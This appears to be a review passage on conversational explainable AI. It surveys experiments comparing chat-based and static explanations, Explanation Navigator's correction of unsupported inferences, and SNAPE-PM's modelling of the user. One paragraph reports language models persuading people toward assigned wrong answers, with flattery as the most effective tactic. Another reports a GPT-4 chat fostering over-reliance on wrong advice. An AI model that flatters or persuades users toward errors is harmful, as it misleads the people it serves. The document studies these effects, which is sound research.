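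In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to formulate questions. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked a narrow range of questions. The team therefore added a *question suggester*, which offers up to three questions as buttons, based on the current plan and the conversation so far. TalkToModel already had a cruder aid, a button that inserted a random training question from a category the user chose. Moore and Swartout's 1990 menus were better adapted to the context, but users first had to highlight the part they wanted explained. The question suggester also helps people who don't know where to start.

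In the main study, users picked 61.7% of their questions from the suggestions. The suggestions probably also influenced what they wanted to know. Questions about whether the plan could include further goals were by far the most common, and Fouilhé and colleagues think this may be because the suggester offered them so often.

In the study, 131 lay participants each planned a family's afternoon by choosing among 19 goals, which had 224 conflicts between them. They earned points for every goal in their plan. One group of 66 used the conversational system, while the other group of 65 chose from a fixed set of questions and received template answers. The conversational group rated their explanations as significantly more helpful. However, they scored an average of 20.8 out of a possible 27 points, compared with 20.5 for the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

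In the conversational group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a moderate correlation of 0.33, but the other group showed no such link. The conversation may have helped those who used it most, but more capable or determined participants may simply have asked more questions. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer.

### Little adaptation to the user

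TalkToModel's dialogue history records what the user has asked about and what the system has calculated. This is enough to work out what "them" refers to, but the history doesn't record what the user knows or why the system worded a reply as it did. A nurse and a machine-learning specialist who type the same question get the same text. TalkToModel also has nothing like PEA's text plan to search when a user is confused.

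*Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022), a proposal for systems of this kind, calls for a user model and cites EDGE's as an early example. It also recommends checking users' understanding often, for example by having them predict what the model being explained will do with new inputs. TalkToModel, SimXAI and the planning system don't make such checks.

Language models make it easier to reword an answer. In the planning system, users can ask for a summary or clarification, and the language model is instructed to adapt to what they want. However, Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries were correct, and they left studying how well it serves different kinds of users to future work.

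In Slack and colleagues' sample dialogue, the user asks TalkToModel which two features matter more than BMI, and it answers "glucose" and "pedigree function". The reply doesn't explain that the pedigree function is a score based on the family's history of diabetes. TalkToModel can define terms on request, which helps users who realise they don't know a term. But a user who guesses its meaning wrongly may base the next question on that guess, and TalkToModel has no operation for correcting it.

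## Experiments comparing dialogue with a static explanation

People in Slack and colleagues' study could look up their answers, so it shows little about what TalkToModel taught them or whether a page of text would have taught them as much. Four controlled experiments from 2023 to 2025 compared dialogue with a static explanation, and several smaller ones followed in 2026. In most of them, people who knew little about machine learning were given explanations of a model's predictions. Together, the experiments measured objective understanding, people's own ratings of their understanding or satisfaction, the quality of their decisions, and their reliance on wrong advice. Dialogue can improve one of these and leave another unchanged or make it worse.

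### Asking, clicking and reading

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) compared talking about an explanation with reading it. The 120 participants, all university students or staff, saw explanations from three image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. Each explanation marked the parts of the picture that most influenced the classifier's answer. The three classifiers always gave the same answer, so participants could judge them only by the parts they had used. For a picture of a Siamese cat, the best classifier used both the head and the body, while one of the others relied partly on the background. For each of five pictures, participants picked the classifier they expected to be most accurate on new pictures.

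Half of them then discussed another picture and its explanation in an online chat. They believed they were chatting with a program, but human experts in machine learning wrote the replies. The other half viewed the same page without the chat for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations. Everyone then repeated the test. Some participants saw explanations made with LIME and others saw ones made with Grad-CAM, which colours the picture like a heatmap.

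| Method and group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Self-rated understanding before (1–7) | Self-rated understanding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% | 4.1 | 4.4 |

Random guessing would score 33%, so people could hardly use LIME's explanations at first. Conversation helped with both methods, but extra reading time made little difference.

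The chats also revealed misreadings that the experts had not foreseen. Several people took the heatmap literally and thought the classifier measured the animals' temperature. One of them asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" An expert in a chat can clear this up in a sentence, but the writer of a static explanation can do so only after learning that readers make the mistake.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested dialogue without a human expert or free typing. The model being explained predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group clicked on preset questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would have to change to reverse the prediction, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The other group received all the explanations at once in a report, in the same order as the question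 list.

Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people unaided. They then saw the model's predictions and explanations for ten cases, and after each one they predicted the model's answer for a slightly altered case. Finally, they predicted the model's answers for the original ten people, with no help. The group that had clicked questions did significantly better in this last test. Mindlin and colleagues adjust the scores for difficulty, which makes the size of the difference hard to picture. Their test statistic implies that a random member of the clicking group outscored a random member of the report group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

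The result is based on 107 of the 200 participants. Most of the exclusion rules were ordinary, such as removing people who failed an attention check or rushed. But Mindlin and colleagues also excluded people who justified their final answers by a "work-life balance" attribute, which the researchers had filled with random values. This rule may have removed the people most confused by their explanations. If the report confused more people than the questions did, the rule would make the report look better than it was, so it may well have worked against the finding.

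Dialogue had no measurable advantage in the most demanding test of understanding. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model of hourly bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. All 42 participants saw plots of how each input affected the prediction. One group could ask a language model for help with the plots, while the other could consult fixed questions and answers on the same topics.

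After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants lost access to the help. They then predicted rentals for new cases and answered questions about how the model behaved and where it went wrong. The chat group got 50% of the behaviour questions and 34% of the error questions right, compared with 47% and 31% for the other group. The chat group's predictions were off by 101 rentals on average, the other group's by 98 and the model's by 121. None of the differences between the groups was significant.

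Kruschel and colleagues call these results preliminary but wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change them. That seems too confident, because a rough calculation from their figures gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way for the questions about the model's behaviour. With a margin that wide, dialogue could still have a useful benefit.

The two experiments may also be compatible. Mindlin and colleagues' report group had to read everything ten times, while the clicking group chose what to read. Kruschel and colleagues let both groups choose. If choosing is what helps, adding a language model would have made little difference in their experiment.

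### Feeling that one has understood

Mindlin and colleagues' clicking group learned more than the report group, but its members did not rate their understanding higher or feel more confident in their final answers. People also misjudged which questions had taught them something. Those who asked more about single attributes tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51), although more able participants may simply have asked more. Yet both the best and the worst performers rated the question about the effect of changing one attribute while the rest stay the same as the least useful.

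Zhang and colleagues' figures show a similar mismatch. Before the chats, people given Grad-CAM explanations chose the right classifier more than twice as often as those given LIME explanations, but the two groups rated their own understanding about the same.

People have to apply an explanation to a case to pass a test, but they can rate it just by remembering how easy it was to follow. They also have little to compare it with, since nobody in these two experiments saw both versions. Asking more questions can even lower a rating, because someone who has asked about a model from several angles has seen more of its oddities than someone who has read one tidy sentence about it.

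In *Tell me more* (2024), Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues had 54 people play loan applicants and question a chatbot about a model's decision. Everyone could ask several preset questions. One group of 25 got a single explanation for each question, while the other 29 could then ask for more information, a different explanation, or a check on the one they had. The follow-up group gave more favourable answers to six questions about satisfaction, but the paper compares only the numbers of answers, without a significance test. The study did not test understanding, and satisfaction can rise for reasons unrelated to dialogue.

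They credit the follow-ups, but the chatbot also gave that group a written commentary on every explanation, whether or not anyone asked. The other group received only the output of the explanation methods, and five of its members said they would have liked more text. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's description to seven kinds of explanation chart raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and trust by 0.26, even though participants could not ask questions. Much of the follow-up group's satisfaction could therefore have come from the commentary.

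*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), which examined learning through conversation with language models, similarly concluded that evaluations should not treat gains in confidence and gains in knowledge as interchangeable, because it found that they depended on different things. A confident user may have misread an explanation, a problem that *Explanation Navigator* (2026) addresses.

### Following wrong advice

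*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) examines how people use advice after it has been explained to them. The 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw a model's advice and could change their decisions. The model was right 70% of the time.

One group got the advice with no explanation. A second could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and a third could get the same five from a chatbot by pressing buttons. A fourth used a version of that chatbot that steered participants towards the three features they had named as reasons for their first decision. The last group could type anything to a chatbot built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The last two columns of the table cover only cases where a person's first decision differed from the model's advice.

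| Explanation | Average time (minutes) | Correct decisions | Switched when the model was right | Kept their own answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Steered chat with buttons | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The last column shows over-reliance. People who were right kept their decision more than half the time without explanations, but gave it up nine times out of ten when they could talk to GPT-4.

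The share of correct decisions hides this, and it did not differ significantly between the groups. Suppose someone disagrees with the model about four applicants, and the model is right about two of them. If they never switch, they get two right. If they always switch, they also get two right. A study that measured only the quality of decisions would have found the GPT-4 chat harmless. (All five groups would in fact have done better by following the model every time, but nobody would want that from a person whose job is to catch its mistakes.)

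He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, the common tendency of people to think they understand how something works better than they do. People who rated their understanding and trust higher did rely more on wrong advice. There may also be a simpler mechanism. An explanation of this kind describes what the model based its prediction on, so it can be accurate and easy to follow even when the prediction is wrong. It then gives the user a reason to agree without giving them any reason to object. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time when it came with a written explanation and 69.9% when it didn't. The effect was not significantly different for incorrect advice, so the explanations made people more compliant without helping them tell good advice from bad.

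It is less clear that conversation caused the drop in self-reliance. Most of the drop came with the dashboard, which involves no conversation. The two button chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard, but the GPT-4 chat was significantly worse. This suggests that the cause was GPT-4's fluent, agreeable prose rather than turn-taking, although users of the GPT-4 chat could also type freely and spent the longest on the task. He and colleagues added this group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so the comparison is weaker than the others.

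They also report that the GPT-4 group understood the model's features worst, by an objective measure. This measure compares the three features that participants said had influenced their own decision with the features that mattered most to the model. A participant who saw which features the model relied on, but thought them a foolish basis for the decision and used others, would score badly. According to the abstract, conversation gave people a better understanding than the dashboard did, but the tests found no significant difference in participants' own ratings.

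Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, report the same pattern among 57 people who checked alerts about attacks on drones. Counting this as a replication would be a mistake, because two separate experiments would almost never produce results that match so closely. For four measures of reliance, the averages match those of He and colleagues' no-explanation, dashboard and GPT-4 groups to two decimal places, and all five test statistics are identical, even though the studies differ in their tasks, number of groups and number of participants.

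There is better independent evidence on explanations of a subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about science, logic and probability. For some questions, a language model then argued for an answer it had been assigned, which could be right or wrong. Five-minute conversations were substantially more persuasive than a static hint. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, people could not tell the two models apart, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

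The hint only stated an answer, such as "The correct answer is: A", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of conversation from the effect of hearing any argument at all. A written argument of the same length would have been a fairer comparison. The finding about feedback matters more here, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake, and so has little chance to discover that a persuasive explainer is often wrong.

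### What else differed between the groups

Dialogue usually takes longer than reading, and the extra time alone could improve understanding. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave readers as much time as the average conversation took. Wijekoon and colleagues did not match the times, and their follow-up group took 18 minutes on average, compared with 13 for the other group. In He and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4 chat took almost twice as long as the dashboard, perhaps partly because chat users had to view at least two kinds of explanation for each applicant. The extra time evidently did not make them more critical. In Fouilhé and colleagues' planning study, both groups took 14 minutes, so extra time cannot explain why the conversational group found its explanations more helpful.

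The amount of information is harder to equalise. Zhang and colleagues' readers had no way to get answers to the 397 questions that the other group asked. About two thirds of those questions were about the basics of machine learning, the purpose of explanation methods, or how LIME and Grad-CAM work, and only 16 were about how to read the pictures. A few pages of background might therefore have given the readers much of the same benefit. Mindlin and colleagues controlled for information best, since they gave their readers a report containing every explanation that the other group could ask for. Those readers still learned less than the other group.

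The clicking group may have learned more because they got answers to the questions they had, because they received the material in small pieces, or because choosing a question made them think. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing each reader the transcript of another participant's session, one answer at a time. The reader would see the same material in the same order, but only the original participant would have chosen it. If the readers learned as much as the original participants, choice would not be the cause.

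It also matters who answers. The best result for free conversation came from Zhang and colleagues' study, in which human experts answered participants who thought they were talking to a program. The benefit therefore didn't depend on knowing that a person was answering, but it did depend on what the experts wrote. GPT-4 did harm in one experiment, and the language model in Kruschel and colleagues' study did neither harm nor measurable good. Neither result shows what a better model could do, but we can't assume that Zhang and colleagues' result holds for programs. The risk may even be greater with a program, since people in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%.

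*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) is the cleanest comparison of interfaces, but also the smallest. It gave five people with healthcare backgrounds the same heart-disease model and explanation methods through both a chat and a dashboard. The chatbot's language model only chose which methods to run. Templates displayed the results, which the language model never saw, so it could not add arguments of its own. The participants found the chat easier to start with and the dashboard better for seeing everything at once, and showed no clear preference. The researchers interviewed three of them, and all three wanted both interfaces in one tool. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but their lack of a clear preference is a further reason to doubt that dialogue itself gave TalkToModel its large advantage over a dashboard.

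### Being able to ask and getting a fitted answer

An explanation is interactive if the user can influence what comes next, and adaptive if the explainer fits it to that user. The two often occur together, but neither requires the other. TAILOR adapts its description of a microphone to the reader, who cannot request specific information. In Mindlin and colleagues' system, users can choose questions, but everyone who clicks the same question about the same case gets the same text, regardless of their expertise.

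The difference decides which of Moore and Paris's requirements an experiment tests:

| Study | What differed between the groups | Requirement tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A human expert answered, or nobody did | Responsiveness, flexibility and sensitivity, all at once |
| Mindlin and colleagues | People chose questions or read everything | Part of responsiveness: asking, but not asking again in another way |
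| Wijekoon and colleagues | People could follow up, and also got more text | Responsiveness, mixed with the amount of information |
| He and colleagues | Dashboard, buttons or free chat | Mainly the interface; sensitivity in one comparison |
| Kruschel and colleagues | A language model or fixed answers | Mainly responsiveness |

The experts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could reword an answer, switch to an example, or drop a technical term that had confused someone. Participants gained from some mixture of asking questions and receiving tailored answers, but we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups: one that reads a fixed text, one that reads a text tailored to each reader's answers on a short test, one that asks questions and gets fixed replies, and one that asks questions and gets tailored replies.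 Zhang and colleagues ran only the first and the last. Nguyen and colleagues' SimXAI experiment doesn't separate the effects either, because both of its groups talked to a dialogue system, and the systems differed mainly in how well they followed the conversation.

The two button chats in He et al.'s study come closest to isolating the effect of adaptation. They were equally interactive, but only one took account of the user, by relating its explanations to the features the user had named. The researchers expected this to make people more critical of the advice, but it made no significant difference to trust or over-reliance. However, the adaptation was slight. The chatbot had information about three reasons behind the user's decision but none about what the user understood, so it could not have detected that someone was misreading a chart.

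Other studies have tested adaptation without dialogue. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model adapts explanations of task plans for non-experts, experts in the field or AI experts. Readers tended to understand the adapted versions better than the initial ones. They could often tell whom a text was for, though this was hardest with the texts for non-experts. However, Mindlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive explanations did not consistently produce better understanding than fixed ones.

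## Explanation Navigator: correcting a question that rests on a misreading

A user who misreads an explanation may ask a clear follow-up question that makes sense only because of the misreading. Answering it, even in a way that suits the user, may leave the misreading in place. *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (Kaplan, 1978) describes a similar problem in programs that search databases. Suppose someone asks which of a shop's departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners, when no department sells knives. "None" is correct, but the person will still believe that some department sells knives. When a search found nothing, Kaplan's program CO-OP checked whether the question rested on such a false belief and corrected any it found instead of answering "None".

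*Explanation Navigator*, by Yueqing Xuan, Kacper Sokol and Danula Hettiachchi, deals with mistakes about what an explanation of a model's predictions can show. A user may read every number in an explanation correctly and still draw a conclusion that it doesn't support.

### Why a negative contribution doesn't mean "increase it"

The predictions concern people who want a higher credit card limit. A neural network gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and a score of at least 50 means approval. It uses six features: the share of available credit already used, the rate of on-time payments, the number of past loans, the share of loans not yet paid off, the months since the last late payment, and the months since the last credit application. The researchers trained it on real data about home credit lines, and it was 73% accurate.

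An applicant called Alex scores 31. A SHAP feature-importance chart shows how many points each feature added to or subtracted from his score. One participant in the researchers' interviews said that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

An invented example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose a simpler model just adds up points for each feature, and awards these points for the number of loans:

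| Number of loans | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points towards the score | 6 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

In a model like this one, SHAP calculates a feature's contribution as the points an applicant gets for it minus the average applicants get. If the average is 10, an applicant with two loans and one with eight both have a contribution of −4. Three more loans would raise the first applicant's score by 8 points and lower the second's by 4. Their charts show the same bar for this feature, so nobody could tell from the bar which applicant's score would rise with more loans.

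Common sense prevents some of these mistakes. Few people would advise an applicant to use more of their credit because "credit used" had a negative bar. But common sense is of little help with the number of loans.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. For models as flexible as typical neural networks, someone who knows only the SHAP contributions may do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the prediction. Linear models are an exception, and for other models Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times with changed inputs.

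An *individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve* does this for one feature. The program takes one applicant, holds five features fixed, runs the model with many values of the sixth, and plots the scores. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these plots because an average over many cases can hide opposite effects. In a model of Boston house prices, the average curve for home age was nearly flat, but in the individual curves, age appeared to raise the predicted price in districts where homes had more rooms and lower it in the others. An ICE curve for Alex answers the question about his loans but may not apply to anyone else.

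### Interviews with nine people

The researchers interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each interview had three stages. In the first, participants studied three explanations of Alex's score: the feature-importance chart, a counterfactual explanation showing the smallest changes that would get him approved, and his ICE curves. After each one, they answered the same four questions using only that explanation, and described their reasoning. The table has a number only where the explanation could not answer the question. The number is how many of the nine participants answered anyway by relying on an unsupported assumption.

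| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | Supported | 7 | 9 |
| Did Alex's current value of a feature count for or against him? | Supported | 4 | 6 |
| Would raising a feature raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Supported |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Supported | Supported |

People generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the information they wanted, they rarely noticed and instead made up a rule for inferring it. All nine took the steepness or shape of an ICE curve as a measure of the feature's importance, and all nine thought Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones, although a feature can be very important and still be hard to change enough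 to alter the outcome.

One of the entries marked "supported" is doubtful. All nine answered the last question by using the ICE curves to add up the effects of separate changes. This works only if the features don't interact, and in a neural network they may well interact. The researchers' later experiment avoided this problem by asking for a single change.

The researchers call an explanation *leaky* when users need to know a hidden detail to tell whether an inference is valid. The term comes from software, where a leaky abstraction is a simplification that fails to hide everything it was meant to hide. The feature-importance chart hides the comparison with an average applicant. Users can rank the features without knowing about the comparison, but they need it to see why a negative bar doesn't tell them what to change. Whether the chart is leaky therefore depends on the user's question.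 The researchers call an inference *out-of-scope* when it goes beyond what the explanation supports.

People may make such inferences less readily than the interviews suggest, because the questions were loaded in much the way Kaplan described. An interviewer who asks which three features had the biggest impact implies that the explanation contains the answer. But the same group had found much the same thing in an earlier experiment that offered "cannot infer from the explanation" as an answer. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of disease. Given a feature-importance chart, 68% correctly judged a statement about what it showed. People did much worse on statements the explanation couldn't settle, such as whether increasing two of the features would increase the predicted risk.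 The best result on such statements was 39%, with counterfactual explanations, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. With feature importance, people who accepted the unsupported statement were more confident than those who didn't.

### More explanations did not remove the error

In the second stage of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answer to every question. Most still settled on a favourite explanation and kept using it for everything rather than changing their minds, which suggests that missing information was not the only problem. The participant who had misread the negative bars ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the feature-importance chart appeared to agree, and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another couldn't make sense of the feature-importance chart and ignored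 it.

In the third stage, participants chose one explanation and asked a chatbot about the model and its decisions. The chatbot called tools, like the explainers that replaced TalkToModel's parser, and didn't mention that the user's earlier inference was unsupported. One participant read about feature importance but still believed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the important ones. Another still preferred to rank features by their ICE curves, because these showed "not just ... where I am now but also [about] the changes".

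The researchers report these cases without counting how many people corrected themselves, and they had no comparison group. The interviews show that people can keep a misreading even after getting the right answer, but not how often this happens.

### Correcting the inference before explaining again

The Navigator adds the missing correction. Suppose a user looking at Alex's feature-importance chart asks, "Would my score go up if I had more loans?"

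1. *Identify what the user wants to know.* A language model, GPT-5.1, classes this as a question about the effect of raising a feature.
2. *Compare it with what the current explanation can support.* The Navigator has an entry on each explanation method that covers its purpose, how it works and what nobody can infer from it. According to the entry on feature importance, the chart compares the applicant's current values with those of an average applicant and does not predict the effect of changes.
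3. *Explain why the inference fails.* The Navigator puts the relevant part of that entry into plain language. It leaves out the method's other limitations, which the user would have to sort through.
4. *Offer an explanation that does answer the question.* It computes the ICE curve for the number of loans, displays it and explains why it is suitable. The original chart stays on the screen so that the user can compare them.

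If the current explanation is enough to answer the question, the Navigator skips the last two steps and answers directly. When the researchers checked 100 questions from their later experiment, they found that the language model chose the right function for 83. They did not report how often its corrections were right, which matters more because a wrong correction would lead the user to give up a valid inference.

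McCoy (1988), in *Reasoning on a Highlighted User Model to Respond to Misconceptions*, found in transcripts that people correcting a mistake typically deny it, state the truth, and then refute the reasoning that may have led to it. Someone who thinks whales are fish might be told that whales are mammals, that the confusion is natural because they have fins and live in water, but that they breathe with lungs. McCoy's program ROMPER chose what to refute by searching a model of the user's beliefs, including false ones, which PEA's overlay model could not represent. However, McCoy assumed this model was already available, so ROMPER did not have to build it.

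The Navigator has no user model. Its entries list misreadings that came up in the interviews, and when someone asks a question linked to one of them, it gives the correction in case that person has made the mistake. This is much easier than working out what a particular person believes, but it is less precise. Someone may ask whether more loans would help out of curiosity, without having inferred anything from the chart. That user gets an unnecessary correction, though a short one.

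The researchers also drew on education research on *refutation texts*, which name a misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. According to a meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), these texts consistently worked better than texts without a refutation.

### An experiment with 316 people

The Navigator's main test had six groups of 51 to 54 people. Three groups saw feature-importance charts and three saw ICE curves. For each type of explanation, one group got only the explanation and a short note about what it showed, a second could also use a version of the Navigator that stopped after the correction, and a third could use the full Navigator. Participants with either version of the chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

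Everyone then took a test about two new applicants, without the chatbot, so they had to rely on what they had learned from it. Four of the ten questions were ones that the explanation on the screen could answer. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people chose it for those six:

| Group | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
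| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Correction only | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full Navigator raised recognition of unsupported inferences by 37 percentage points for feature importance and 44 for ICE curves. It beat the correction-only version by 16 and 26 points, respectively. All these differences were statistically significant.

People could have achieved this by becoming suspicious of everything and answering "cannot tell" more often. If they had, they would have done worse on the four answerable questions, but they did better. For feature importance, the share of correct answers to those questions was 67.6% with the explanation only, 79.2% with the correction-only version and 80.4% with the full Navigator. For ICE curves, it was 13.4 points higher with the full Navigator than with the explanation only. The full Navigator had no significant advantage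 over the correction-only version on these questions, which makes sense, since the two versions handle them in the same way. (The paper's overall scores for two of the feature-importance groups don't follow from its separate scores for the two kinds of question, so the separate scores are the ones to go by.)

Despite the improvements, people's ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly between the groups. With feature importance, people who got only corrections rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, although they saw the same chart and understood it better. This was presumably because they had learned how much it left out. The full Navigator removed this effect, and people found it more useful than the correction-only version. For ICE curves, ratings of detail did not differ significantly.

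### What caused the improvement

The comparison between the explanation alone and the full Navigator is not quite fair. Only the chatbot groups read instructions to find out what the explanation "can or cannot provide", with sample questions such as whether it applied to other applicants. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study. The explanation-only group knew that the test would ask whether the chart contained enough information, but had no practice with such questions. A page with the same instructions and a list of common misreadings might have produced some of the same benefit.

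The two chatbot groups had the same instructions and spent about the same time on the task, so the difference between them is better evidence. It shows that a correction works better when the user also gets an explanation that answers the question. The researchers suggest that the contrast between the two explanations makes the limits of the first easier to understand.

The experiment provides weaker support for correcting the user first, since it had no group with an ordinary chatbot, which would have given the second explanation without the correction. The researchers left this group out because the ordinary chatbot had already failed in the interviews. But the interviews had nine participants and no scores, so nobody knows how much of the full Navigator's advantage an ordinary chatbot would have achieved. The order is also untested, because no group got the correction after the second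 explanation.

Even with the full Navigator, people drew unsupported conclusions or made other mistakes on more than a third of the six questions. The study covered only two kinds of explanation and one subject, and most participants were non-technical. It tested whether people understood the limits of an explanation, not whether they would give Alex better advice or notice that the model was wrong about him.

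### When another strategy is not enough

Switching to another strategy, as PEA does, suits a user who types "Huh?", because that user knows they haven't understood something. A user who has misread an explanation thinks they already understand it, and may interpret the alternative explanation to fit the misreading, like the participant who thought the feature-importance chart confirmed the ICE curves. Offering this user another explanation can make the mistake harder to correct.

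Fidelity doesn't prevent the problem either, because even a perfectly accurate chart would not support the participant's advice to increase three features. To catch such errors, an explainer needs to know how to produce each kind of explanation and what people tend to infer wrongly from it. Knowledge of these wrong inferences would be a useful addition to Moore and Paris's requirements.

People took the Navigator's test straight after using it, so it is unclear how long a correction lasts. Studies of teachers and students with false beliefs about learning and the brain have had mixed results. In *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, refutation texts weakened such beliefs, but the effect soon disappeared. *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students' and Teachers' Later Reasoning* found that giving a reason made no clear difference after a week but made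 corrections more effective after a month. However, a review, *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, describes an experiment in which the sentence "This statement is false" alone worked as well as longer corrections after both a week and a month. A lasting correction may therefore require the Navigator's explanation of why an inference fails, or users may only need to be told that it fails.

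The Navigator also depends on the user to ask a question that reveals the misreading. In the experiment, a language model classified 77.5% of the questions as going beyond what the explanation on the screen could support. But participants had been told to explore those limits, and they asked an average of 11 or 12 questions when at least ten were required. If users are too sure of a misreading to ask about it, the Navigator could ask them questions, as EDGE did. The researchers' test already contains suitable ones.

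## SNAPE-PM: choosing the next step from an estimate of the listener

The Navigator corrects common misreadings but keeps no record of the person asking. SNAPE-PM, a program from Bielefeld University that teaches people the board game Quarto one or two facts at a time, keeps a detailed estimate of the individual user. It revises this estimate after every step and uses it to choose the next fact and how to present it.

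In Quarto, two players take turns placing pieces on a board. A player wins by being the first to complete a row of four pieces that share a feature, such as colour or height. Unusually, your opponent chooses the piece you have to place. Like EDGE, SNAPE-PM explains a subject rather than a prediction.

Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025) described the program in *SNAPE-PM* and ran it with simulated users. The journal version, *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), reports a test with real users.

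### What the program keeps track of

SNAPE-PM uses a *knowledge graph* to record what the user has understood. Each link in this network represents one fact, such as that Quarto has a strategy or that the strategy is complex. The builders rated each fact's complexity from 1 to 3 and listed its preconditions, which are other facts that help a person understand it. They also grouped the facts into blocks, and SNAPE-PM normally finishes one block before it starts the next. The grouping follows *Exploring the Semantic Dialogue Patterns of Explanations* (Fisher, Robrecht and colleagues, 2023), which studied how people structure explanations in 51 conversations where one person explained a game to another.

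The graph also holds an estimated *level of understanding* for each fact. After each message, the user can click a happy or an unhappy smiley, type a question, or do nothing. A happy smiley raises the level for the facts in the message, and an unhappy one lowers it. Once a fact's level passes a threshold, the program treats it as understood.

A second record covers four features of the user as a listener:

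- *Expertise* is experience with board games in general. The program infers it from how often the user gives positive feedback.
- *Cognitive load* is how much of the user's working memory is in use. The estimate rises when users type more slowly and delete more than they usually do, and it also depends on their expertise.
- *Attentiveness* is whether the user is following at all. The program infers it from how often the user reacts, positively or negatively.
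- *Cooperativeness* is the user's willingness to speak up. The program infers it from how often the user types something, and from attentiveness.

The link between expertise and positive feedback comes from an experiment with SNAPE, an earlier version of the program. People who considered themselves more experienced clicked the positive button more often, but their experience had no clear relation to how often they gave negative feedback.

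Buhl, Wrede and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptation* that early systems for explaining AI tended to treat such characteristics as static, and that newer ones are beginning to adapt during the explanation. EDGE was an early exception, since it could move a user from one stereotype to another after a single reply. Buhl and her co-authors follow tutoring research in dividing adaptation into monitoring and *scaffolding*, which means adjusting help and difficulty based on what monitoring shows. SNAPE-PM has a separate component for each.

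### Updating the estimate

The monitoring component is a *dynamic Bayesian network*. A Bayesian network is a set of uncertain quantities with probabilities that describe how they depend on each other. When the program observes one quantity, it recalculates the probabilities of the others. A dynamic network repeats the same quantities at every time step and links each step to the one before. In SNAPE-PM, each of the four features can be low, medium or high. The program can't observe these features, so it estimates them from the user's feedback and typing.

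For expertise, Robrecht and colleagues give this formula:

P(E₁…Eₙ, pos₁…posₙ) = P(E₁) × P(pos₁) × ∏ P(Eₜ | Eₜ₋₁) × P(posₜ | Eₜ)

Eₜ is the user's expertise at step t, and posₜ is whether the user gave positive feedback at that step. The sign ∏ means that the program multiplies the two terms after it for every step from the second to the last. The first of these terms is the probability of a level of expertise given the level one step earlier, and it keeps the estimate from jumping about. The second is the probability of positive feedback from a user at that level. (As published, the formula gives the first piece of feedback no connection with expertise, so the estimate only starts to respond at the second step.)

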